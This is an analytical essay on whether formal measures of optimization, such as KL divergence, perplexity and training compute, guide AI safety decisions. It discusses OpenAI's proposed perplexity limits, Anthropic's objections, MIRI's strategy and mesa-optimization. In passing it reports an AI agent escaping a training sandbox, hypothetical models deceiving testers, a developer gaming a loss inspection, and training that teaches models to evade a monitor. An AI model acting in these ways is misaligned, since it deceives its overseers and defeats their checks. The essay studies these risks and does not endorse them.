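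A budget in nats is still easy to misread. Divergence adds up over the tokens of a text, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 nats for an agent that writes 100,000. The count also resets if the developer uses the latest model as the reference for the next round. In the bell-curve case, ten rounds of 8 nats each add up to 80 nats, but together they raise the average reward by 40 standard deviations, which puts the final model 800 nats from the original.

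Setting β is usually a decision about quality. The natural way is to try several penalty strengths, have people or a better reward model compare the answers, and keep the version rated best. This can protect against overoptimization, but so can stopping training earlier, and the penalty achieved little more than that in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Choosing which version of a model to release would become a safety decision if a developer gave up some quality to avoid harm. Suppose people like the answers best at a KL divergence of 16 nats, but the model deceives testers in 3% of trials at 16 nats and in 1% at 8 nats. A company that releases the 8-nat version has made a safety decision, but it made that decision because of the deception rate. The KL value only identifies the version the company chose, and a count of training steps would identify it equally well.

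KL divergence would change the decision here only if the company rejected the 16-nat version because of the divergence itself. That would be hard to justify, since a low divergence doesn't rule out frequent disasters. KL divergence affects the behavior of many models, but it doesn't pass this test unless a developer can show a record of such a rejection.

### Release decisions and training compute

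For decisions about releasing models, the obvious records are companies' safety policies and the evaluations done under them. Anthropic's evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview included a capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party guide, describes the index, which uses a statistical method, item response theory, to combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

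In a common version of the method, each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 127 should score 21%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, which lets people compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to a companion guide, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

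The index resembles universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's average of an agent's performance over all computable environments. It replaces their environments with tests people chose, and Kolmogorov complexity with difficulties estimated from data. But psychologists developed item response theory to score human tests, so a judge shouldn't credit Legg and Hutter's formula for the index.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. These are useful to know before deciding whether to slow down, but none of them measures how strongly a model steers toward a goal.

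Lawmakers have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations, so this model would be just below the threshold.

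Training compute is at best a rough guide to optimization because it measures how much computation the developer used, not what the model can achieve. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction between effort and power in defending his 2008 measure. As the research group Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations to train would need only about 10²⁴ two years later, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Compute also doesn't depend on what the developer trains the model to do, so a weather model and an agent that runs a company could use the same number of operations.

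One big advantage of compute over the 2008 measure is that a regulator can estimate it before training starts, without anyone having to rank outcomes or agree on a baseline.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something much closer to a decision based on a formula. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits for their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare companies' models and inform shared safety standards.

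Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy or pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, if the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1. The log-perplexity is 1.04 nats and the perplexity is 2.83, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would have a log-perplexity of 0.

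OpenAI published results for 13 models, which it had tested on a fixed set of text from its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities that OpenAI expects |

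On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

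So perplexity hasn't passed the decision test either. A limit has been proposed but not set, and there is no record of a company holding back because of one. OpenAI did make a safety decision in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models, but Constantin reports that this followed an AI agent's escape from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI would presumably have paused even if the escaped model's loss had been slightly higher.

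If companies did adopt a limit, its value would matter a great deal. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the slower rate and less than six months at the faster one.

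Nobody knows which rate to expect. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden change has an ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. If that is right, the fast rate is partly a one-time catch-up, and extrapolating it would make a limit seem more urgent than it is.

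### Objections to the yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

The most serious is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's capability index, and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the losses:

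| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, with almost the same loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides some independent support. The best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss changed little over most of that time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that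 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

Kaplan also thinks a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. For example, a developer could shift 5% of the probability in each of the model's predictions to tokens that never appear. Every correct token would then get 95% of its former probability, which raises the log-perplexity by 0.05 nats, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the table. The developer could undo this after the inspection. An inspector might notice such a crude trick, but a company has many subtler ways to change its training. If a limit were based on loss, loss would therefore have to meet Wentworth's requirement of working under heavy optimization.

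The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds another concern from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the wait at a limit to find better ways to train.

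These objections are strong against a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan would also keep loss and add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two therefore disagree more about how much to rely on loss than about what to track.

The measurement itself also has problems. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts Ord's explanation but suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's negative logarithms add up to 910 nats over a text. If the old tokenizer divides the text into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.91. If a new one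 divides it into 900, the log-perplexity is 1.01. Dividing by the number of characters instead would avoid this problem, but companies would still need to test their models on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨亮, 2026), Pachocki admitted that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to real tasks, and that nobody knows the lowest perplexity achievable on a given text. The lowest possible log-perplexity is the text's Shannon entropy, and the rest is the KL divergence between the text's true distribution and the model's predictions. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the entropy were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. So even a company that knew its model's loss exactly couldn't tell how close the model was to perfect prediction.

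No one knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. This matters more for a limit than for a research tool, because the people who set a limit have to choose a number before they have seen a model that reaches it.

Still, perplexity has some advantages over training compute. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus wasn't sure it was the right one but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects that kind of progress better than a count of operations, which leaves it out.

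### Why a measure of prediction isn't a measure of optimization

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of which outcomes anyone wants. A good predictor of chess games must predict the blunders of weak players as well as the winning moves of strong ones. Perplexity can even favour a model that is right less often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have lower perplexity without being more accurate, if its accuracy is high enough for its confidence.

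For example, suppose two models each have to choose between two options ten times. The cautious model gives the correct option a probability of 60% every time, so it always favours the right one, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. The confident model gives the correct option 99% nine times and 1% once. It favours the wrong option once, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.47.

Training a model to pursue a goal can move the two kinds of measure in opposite directions. Suppose a chess position has two legal moves, and human players choose the winning one 20% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives that move a probability of 20%, and its log-perplexity on human games in this position is 0.50 nats. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the winning move to 99%. The model now wins almost every time, and each win scores 2.3 bits of optimization power against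 the human baseline. But its log-perplexity on the human games has risen to 3.69 nats, because it gives a probability of only 1% to the losing move, which people play 80% of the time.

The companies avoid this problem by measuring loss before reinforcement learning, so the number doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Pachocki would probably reply that prediction comes first, because in his account later techniques mostly harness intelligence that a model acquired by learning to predict. The loss would then indicate how much there is to harness. That is plausible, and it makes perplexity a possible input to optimization, like training compute. But the three OpenAI models with the same loss and scores from 127 to 149 suggest that the rest of the process matters a lot too.

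The two kinds of measure remain distinct despite Wentworth's equivalence between maximizing utility and minimizing description length. Wentworth's agent keeps a fixed code and changes the world so that the code describes it briefly. In language model pretraining, the text is fixed, and training changes the model so that it describes the text briefly. Both processes reduce a number of bits, but only in the first does the reduction measure an agent's effect on the world.

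The main gap in the proposal is reinforcement learning, so a formal measure of what happens there would be more useful to the people setting limits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a candidate, Trait Selection Decomposition, on December 3, the day before Kaplan's reply. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, including misaligned traits. If a developer changed a training environment because of such a number, the framework would arguably pass the decision test, but it is far too new to expect that yet.

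### Strategy and research funding

Measures of optimization could also have influenced safety strategy by changing what researchers think is likely to happen, and so what they work on. The most promising place to look is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in which Yudkowsky asks whether self-improving AI systems would get steadily better, get explosively better, or soon run out of improvements.

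Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. Fermi calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so the team inserted neutron-absorbing rods before adding the 57th. They pulled a rod out a few inches at a time. When k reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and they shut it down after 28 minutes.

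The reaction grew this slowly only because some neutrons were released after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi's k would easily pass the decision test, because the team acted on calculated values and would have handled the rods differently if those values had been different.

Yudkowsky wanted to know the equivalent of k for investment in intelligence. Progress dies out if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, and explodes if it leads to many more. The paper describes optimization power in words, much as the 2008 posts did, but Yudkowsky warned that he had invented this definition for other purposes and that it might not suit reasoning about an intelligence explosion. He thought it might be wiser to use quantities closer to what people can observe, because how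 narrow a target a search hits doesn't correspond very directly to most historical evidence.

Yudkowsky's first examples of evidence use units other than bits. One is that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program a roughly linear increase in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Another is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky called the second example incredibly oversimplified, but said that a more careful analysis of evolutionary selection later in the paper reached roughly the same conclusion. A judge could credit the 2008 measure with the paper's influence only if a step in that analysis needed a value in bits, which is unlikely given Yudkowsky's own doubts about the definition.

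MIRI's later decisions about its research are easier to judge because the organization explained them. It made the theory of agents its main focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. It made its case for deconfusion in 2018, after that move. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares had concluded that the 2017 research push had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

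In 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. Some of its staff had found models such as GPT-4 more impressive than they had predicted, and a poll of most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence.

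MIRI's stated reasons for changing strategy were forecasts and judgments about research and politics, so the change doesn't show that any optimization measure passes this test. But it would be unfair to treat the change as a judgment on the 2008 measure. MIRI judged its theoretical work against an extremely demanding goal and a short deadline, and work that clarified an idea could have been worthwhile and still failed that standard. MIRI also planned to continue some alignment research.

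In 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. Fifteen years earlier, he had argued that dangerous AI should be thought of as a powerful optimization process, but governments would enforce the moratorium by looking for large training runs. That makes sense for a treaty, since inspectors can look for data centres but can't compute a machine's optimization power.

One person at MIRI disagreed with the change of strategy and wanted to keep a substantial focus on research. They thought MIRI should use its experience with the theory of agents to support safety standards. They also thought a priority for the next year or two was to work out a scientifically sound way to regulate AI with metrics.

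## Are informal notions enough?

For many uses of an optimization measure, the alternative is a description in ordinary words. A fair comparison needs a careful description, one that says what the system steers toward and what would have happened without it. Just calling the system a strong optimizer leaves out both. For the tidying robot, a careful description would be that the room would almost certainly have stayed untidy without it. That sentence conveys nearly everything in the robot's 11 bits, and anyone can understand it.

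To find out what a formula adds, a judge can write an argument once in careful words and once with the formula, then list the conclusions that follow only from the second version. Often there are none, but sometimes there is an important one. Suppose a company audits several candidate models and releases the one with the best score, and 1 candidate in 1,000 is deceptive enough to fool the audit. Without a formula, the company can conclude that it should trust the winner's score less as it tries more candidates, but it can't work out when to stop. With a formula, it can use the fact that best-of-n sampling makes any result at most n times as likely as in a single draw. Choosing among 10 candidates therefore leads to a deceptive winner at most 1% of the time, while with 1,000 candidates the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

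Most sceptics would accept that such cases exist, but they doubt whether a simple formula can describe intelligence and optimization in general.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2018. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, whether the object is a lorry or a planet. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for calculating it from an organism's traits. Thick fur helps in the Arctic but hurts in the Sahara, so the equation would have to describe the whole organism and its environment. Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, because human and animal minds are messy and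 so are neural networks.

The formula for optimization power is simple partly because all the complexity is in the baseline. For example, estimating how improbable a taco is in a desert requires knowing a lot about the desert.

Ngo later put more weight on the extremes. One animal can be fitter than another, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit animal would be. Similarly, one agent can be more intelligent than another even if perfect rationality makes no sense. This is another reason to be wary of theorems about what happens as optimizing power goes to infinity, such as those on the railway agent.

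Abram Demski accepted the comparison with fitness, but thought it made the case for theory. Biologists have a lot of useful mathematics about fitness, although their models make false assumptions, such as perfectly separate generations. One example is the Price equation. In its simplest form, it gives the change in a trait's average over one generation:

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

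Suppose half the bacteria in a dish resist an antibiotic and leave three descendants each, while the others leave one. The covariance between resistance and fitness is 0.5 and the average fitness is 2, so by the Price equation the resistant share rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 50% to 75%. The equation doesn't explain why resistant bacteria leave more descendants, and a biologist has to count the descendants before using it.

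Rohin Shah, who shares many of Ngo's doubts, agreed that a theory can have a complicated input if people can estimate it well. The baseline is a complicated input that people can estimate for a language model but not for an agent on the open internet. So the comparison with fitness supports Demski's view for the language model and Ngo's for the agent.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, defended formal theory differently. Kosoy argued that we expect a fairly simple theory of how planets get coastlines, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. A human brain is like that coastline, a particular result of evolution and accident, whereas a theory of intelligence would describe which minds are possible. Another commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes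 about n³ steps, and the methods that take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 are increasingly complicated. Kosoy answered that people can still hope to understand how hard a problem is, even if the best algorithms for it are complicated. That seems right, and it supports measures of optimization more than blueprints for agents, because a measure may only need to describe how well a system does.

Ngo later wrote, in a comment under *Agent foundations*, that he now basically endorses something very close to the view he had criticized, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't answer his earlier argument in the comment, so that argument still deserves a reply.

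### How many layers a theory can support

Shah's own argument has three premises: people struggle to use imprecise theories to build things two or more levels above them, real AI systems are at least that far above theories of ideal agents, and those theories will stay imprecise.

Precision makes it possible to build software in many layers. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about how the chip adds. Because each layer is so reliable, people can build a search engine on top of logic gates. Imprecise theories are still useful for conclusions one step away from the theory. For example, a rough understanding of natural selection is enough to warn doctors that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. But errors accumulate over more steps. A conclusion that survives each step 80% of the time survives five steps only 33% of the time,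 compared with 99.5% if it survives each step 99.9% of the time.

Shah worried that MIRI's theories could help only by changing machine learning, which would then have to produce safe advanced AI. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, riceissa (2020) calls these steps levels of indirection, because machine learning isn't built out of a theory of agents the way a search engine is built out of logic gates.

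David Manheim objected in the comments that extra levels lose accuracy even when a theory is precise. In his view, the advantage of a precise theory is that people can work out how much accuracy they lose. Economists often do better with a model of perfectly rational people than with more realistic psychology, because they know roughly how wrong the rational model is.

Optimization power can meet this standard fairly well. If the baseline probability is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a million, the score is between 10 and 20 bits. This range is wide but still distinguishes the result from one that scores 2 bits or 100. If nobody can give a rough range for the baseline, the score has no error bars, and Shah's worry applies in full.

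Demski also questioned whether safety requires an accurate theory of everything an agent does. People who secure computers need an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and don't usually need an exact model of the attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that a theory several levels away from that system won't provide them.

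Taylor's theorem on quantilizers meets both requirements. It assumes a cap on how much likelier any action becomes, which the sampling method guarantees, and a base distribution whose expected harm people can accept. The theorem applies to the system directly, without further theory. So Shah's argument is a serious problem for measures meant to become foundations for a theory of agents, but much less of one for measures that people apply directly. Shah makes a similar exception for informal ideas. He thought it was important that people had cleared up the confusion behind "we could just unplug it", a confusion directly about AI safety.

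### Whether mathematics improves the words

Even people who expect an informal theory disagree about how to develop it. In the same comments, Ngo said he was excited about imprecise theories of intelligence but not about reaching them through precise technical research. He wanted more cognitive science and less logic. Rob Bensinger of MIRI expected the mathematics to improve the informal descriptions too, partly by revealing that people had been using the wrong concepts.

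Kosoy offered an example from learning theory, the mathematics of when a machine trained on examples will do well on new ones. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. In one such family, each classifier labels points "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it. This family can label two points in all four ways, but with three points it can't label the outer two "yes" and the middle one "no", so its VC dimension is 2.

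A classifier with only one adjustable number can have infinite VC dimension. One example is a classifier that outputs "yes" whenever sin(ax) is positive, where a is the adjustable number. There are arbitrarily large sets of points that it can label in every possible way as a varies. Learning this corrects the plausible informal idea that a classifier's flexibility depends on how many adjustable numbers it has, and it doesn't require computing the VC dimension of a real network.

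This example is also partly discouraging. Shah pointed out that, as far as he knew, theories of generalization didn't give tight error bounds for deep learning's main successes. So a formula can improve how people think about a subject for decades without predicting much about the systems they care about most.

Optimization measures have produced at least one correction as good as the sine example, the theorem by Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed errors. Whether staying close to a reference model offers protection depends on whether "close" means a small KL divergence or a cap on how much likelier any answer becomes. People using only words would have had trouble noticing this difference. The theorem is better evidence for Bensinger's view than anything in the 2020 discussion, although it comes from machine learning theory rather than the work on agents that Bensinger was defending.

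### Theory without experiments

Altair's 2025 essay, *Agent foundations*, argues that theorists of agency don't need experiments at this stage. Powerful agents didn't exist to experiment on, and Altair thought that a lifetime among people already provided enough information about agency, but that researchers didn't yet understand it. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the first reason is now weaker.

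The essay's main comparison is with computing. People deliberately invented the first general-purpose programming languages before building computers that could run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. Altair thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have discovered the theory of computation without first inventing the transistor, if the world had depended on it.

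In a reply to the essay, an anonymous critic argued that humans are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and that anyone can run cheap experiments on current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about humans or these models, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first really powerful AI systems, which will probably be messy too. The critic also suspected that computation is a lucky exception, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't.

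The commenter aysja answered by listing ideas that came from thinking, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great successes could justify many failures. The critic responded that these ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them and corrected their flaws. Both points are fair. The list is good evidence that people can start without experiments, but it doesn't show that they can do without them altogether.

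Altair didn't claim they could. By "experiments" he meant things like training a neural network. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He intended to look for applications once he had a theory that made strong claims, but after more than three years of work he didn't have one yet.

Altair, who said he wasn't very confident in his version, had written that Alan Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers. Two other commenters recalled that Turing developed his theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide which logical statements are provable. If they are right, the comparison with computing is less encouraging, because Turing's definition could be tested immediately on Hilbert's problem, while most proposed definitions of optimization have no comparable problem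 to be tested on.

Mateusz Bagiński suggested that agency might be more like the subjects of complex systems research, where a surprising observation often comes before the theory that explains it. One of his examples was Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's energy use to roughly the three-quarters power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Researchers later derived this pattern from how networks such as blood vessels distribute resources. Similarly, researchers fitted the square-root curves for reward model overoptimization four years before a proof helped explain them.

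The critic's demand seems especially reasonable for optimization measures. A measure is supposed to give weak systems low scores, so its proponents can't say that present systems are too weak for it to apply, as someone with a theory of powerful agents might. Researchers have tested measures of goal-directedness on language models, though only in simple tasks. Altair has illustrated his measures with craters, coins and grids of cells. These examples make the definitions clear but don't show that the scores are meaningful for a modern AI system.

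Nate Showell, another commenter, compared the field to string theory, whose critics complain that experiments can't reach its subject matter. Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples. Cole Wyeth offered one, that language models would do reasonably well at approximating Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction, without special training. Wyeth said that they apparently do, but admitted that the connection to theory was very loose. The example also concerns how well models predict, so it doesn't support any measure of optimization.

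### Looking for a decisive answer

*Bunk in AF* argues that either agency has an abstract theory like that of computation, which wouldn't need experiments, or no such field exists and researchers should turn its useful parts into ordinary empirical work. It therefore rejects the compromise many people would accept, that the theory of agents needs more contact with experiments. A defender of the field and a sceptic may agree that some bad theories would benefit from experiments, but the defender wants to remove those theories from the field, while the sceptic thinks only those theories are worth saving.

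This choice is too strict for optimization measures. KL divergence can be defined without experiments, but people needed experiments to learn that it tracks overoptimization well within one training method and badly between methods. Those experiments are a large part of the reason to use the measure, even if one doesn't count them as part of the theory.

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished post from 2026, argues that sceptics have never refuted the field. People try, fail and give up, but that doesn't show the goal is impossible. The post proposes a refutation modelled on Immanuel Kant's attack on proofs of God's existence. A sceptic would list every level of abstraction at which someone could define agency, then show that no definition has enough content to support the theory people want. Computation, for comparison, has a useful definition at several levels: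 what an ideal machine can compute at all, how difficulty grows with problem size, what is feasible in our universe, and what a particular chip does.

Nobody has completed this exercise for agency, but it is easy to begin for optimization power. At the most abstract level, the measure needs only a ranking and a probability distribution. It would work in a universe with different physics, so the formula alone contains no information about ours. People can prove theorems at that level, but they can't use them to find out which real systems are dangerous until someone does the hard work of supplying a baseline from the real world. Shannon's entropy has the same limitation, so this doesn't refute the measure.

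### What an informal definition achieved

The best case for informal notions is probably the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The definition requires a system to search internally for options that score high on an explicit objective, and doesn't involve any number.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses an informal notion of optimization to separate what training optimizes a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A training process searches for a model that does well on a "base objective", such as a reward. If the model it finds also runs a search, that model is a "mesa-optimizer", and its "mesa-objective" may differ from the base objective. In one example, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned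 to seek doors or to seek red things. Both goals earn full reward in training, and the difference appears only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors.

The distinction let Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment is getting a model to pursue that objective. A developer could solve outer alignment completely and still end up with a dangerous model. Other researchers adopted these terms, including some who disliked the paper's definition of an optimizer. By the confusion test, the distinction has done better than any formula for optimization.

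The paper does use the 2008 measure once, to argue that varied environments make mesa-optimizers more likely. Suppose training supplies P bits of optimization, and the environment contains N situations that each require a completely different policy. Producing a model that can do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) bits. The remaining bits go into tuning the model's behaviour, and all N situations have to share them. Training then favours the x that maximizes

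(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, if P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the results are:

| Situations (N) | Tuning per situation (bits) | Model's own search, x (bits) | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't depend on bits, since replacing them with "units of effort" would give the same result. The argument in words is that training has to tune a model separately for each situation, while a model that has learned to search can use the same ability in all of them. The paper also treats P as roughly proportional to the number of training steps, which makes it a measure of effort, and Yudkowsky had distinguished effort from optimization power. The sum also assumes that one bit of tuning improves performance exactly as much as one bit of search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy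 model with many questionable simplifications.

### Where its vagueness caused trouble

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged two limitations that turned out to matter. "Optimizer" had no general and precise definition, which would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one. They also assumed that a system that searches will have coherent goals, though they noted that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having such goals.

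One dispute was about humans, whom the paper uses as an example of mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. A critic argued that people don't fit the definition because they usually consider only three or four options, they rely mostly on habits and rules of thumb, and the brain doesn't seem to contain an explicit objective. Another participant replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched for plans that served their goal. The two then disagreed about whether an objective stored in the connections between neurons counts as "explicit". The critic thought it did only if someone could easily extract it.

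The critic also described a simple neural network that learns to collect keys and open chests in a maze. The network can earn reward effectively by heading for the nearest key, without searching through plans. If its surroundings change so that more keys no longer help, it may keep collecting them. The 2019 paper warned about this kind of failure, but the network isn't an optimizer by the paper's definition. The critic preferred the term "malign generalization", for systems whose behaviour in new conditions is so bad that people would rather they failed completely. One of the paper's authors agreed that talk of mesa-optimizers was too specific, but wanted to keep the idea that a system's goals can differ from the reward that shaped it.

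Demski's *Selection vs Control* has another awkward case. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by fixed equations. If it doesn't search, it lacks a "goal" in the 2019 sense, even though it is still dangerous to anyone near the target.

A measure of behaviour would let people discuss such systems without deciding whether they search. Suppose the network has four possible moves at each step and always moves toward the nearest key. As long as the keys and chests lie in the same direction, its maximum entropy goal-directedness is 2 bits per move for either goal. If their directions become unrelated, it still scores 2 bits for keys but zero for chests. Two researchers could agree on these numbers while disagreeing about what happens inside the network. In a case this simple, though, they could just count the moves toward keys and toward chests. The formula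 would be more useful if each goal made several moves reasonable to different degrees.

Researchers could not tell from any measure of behaviour whether a system runs a search, which is the question the definition was meant for. They would have to look inside the model and agree on what a search looks like. That requires a sharper definition, which might be formal without involving any quantity.

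### "Optimization pressure"

People who talk about optimization pressure may mean the number of options a process tries, the weight it gives to the reward, how far it moves the model, or how improbable its results are. These measures can disagree about which of two processes applied more pressure. Suppose one team picks the best of 1,024 answers, which gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original model. Another team trains a model for 10,000 steps under a heavy penalty and ends up 2 nats from where it started. Each team can truthfully claim to have applied more pressure, because the first moved further and the second took more steps.

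Formal writers don't agree on what "pressure" means either. The commenter who separated power from pressure used the word for the bits in a single run, while *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses it for a weight on the proxy reward. People can resolve the disagreement by naming the quantity they mean in plain English.

Some informal uses of "optimization" don't need a quantity. For example, a common warning is to avoid putting optimization pressure on a monitor, meaning that developers shouldn't train a model to stop setting off the system that watches it for bad behaviour. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of every 100 bad actions, and the developers penalize each one it catches until the alarms stop. They never penalized the 10 it missed, and actions like them may have become more common, so the developers can't conclude much from the lack of alarms. The warning is about what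 the training rewards, and KL divergence wouldn't make it clearer.

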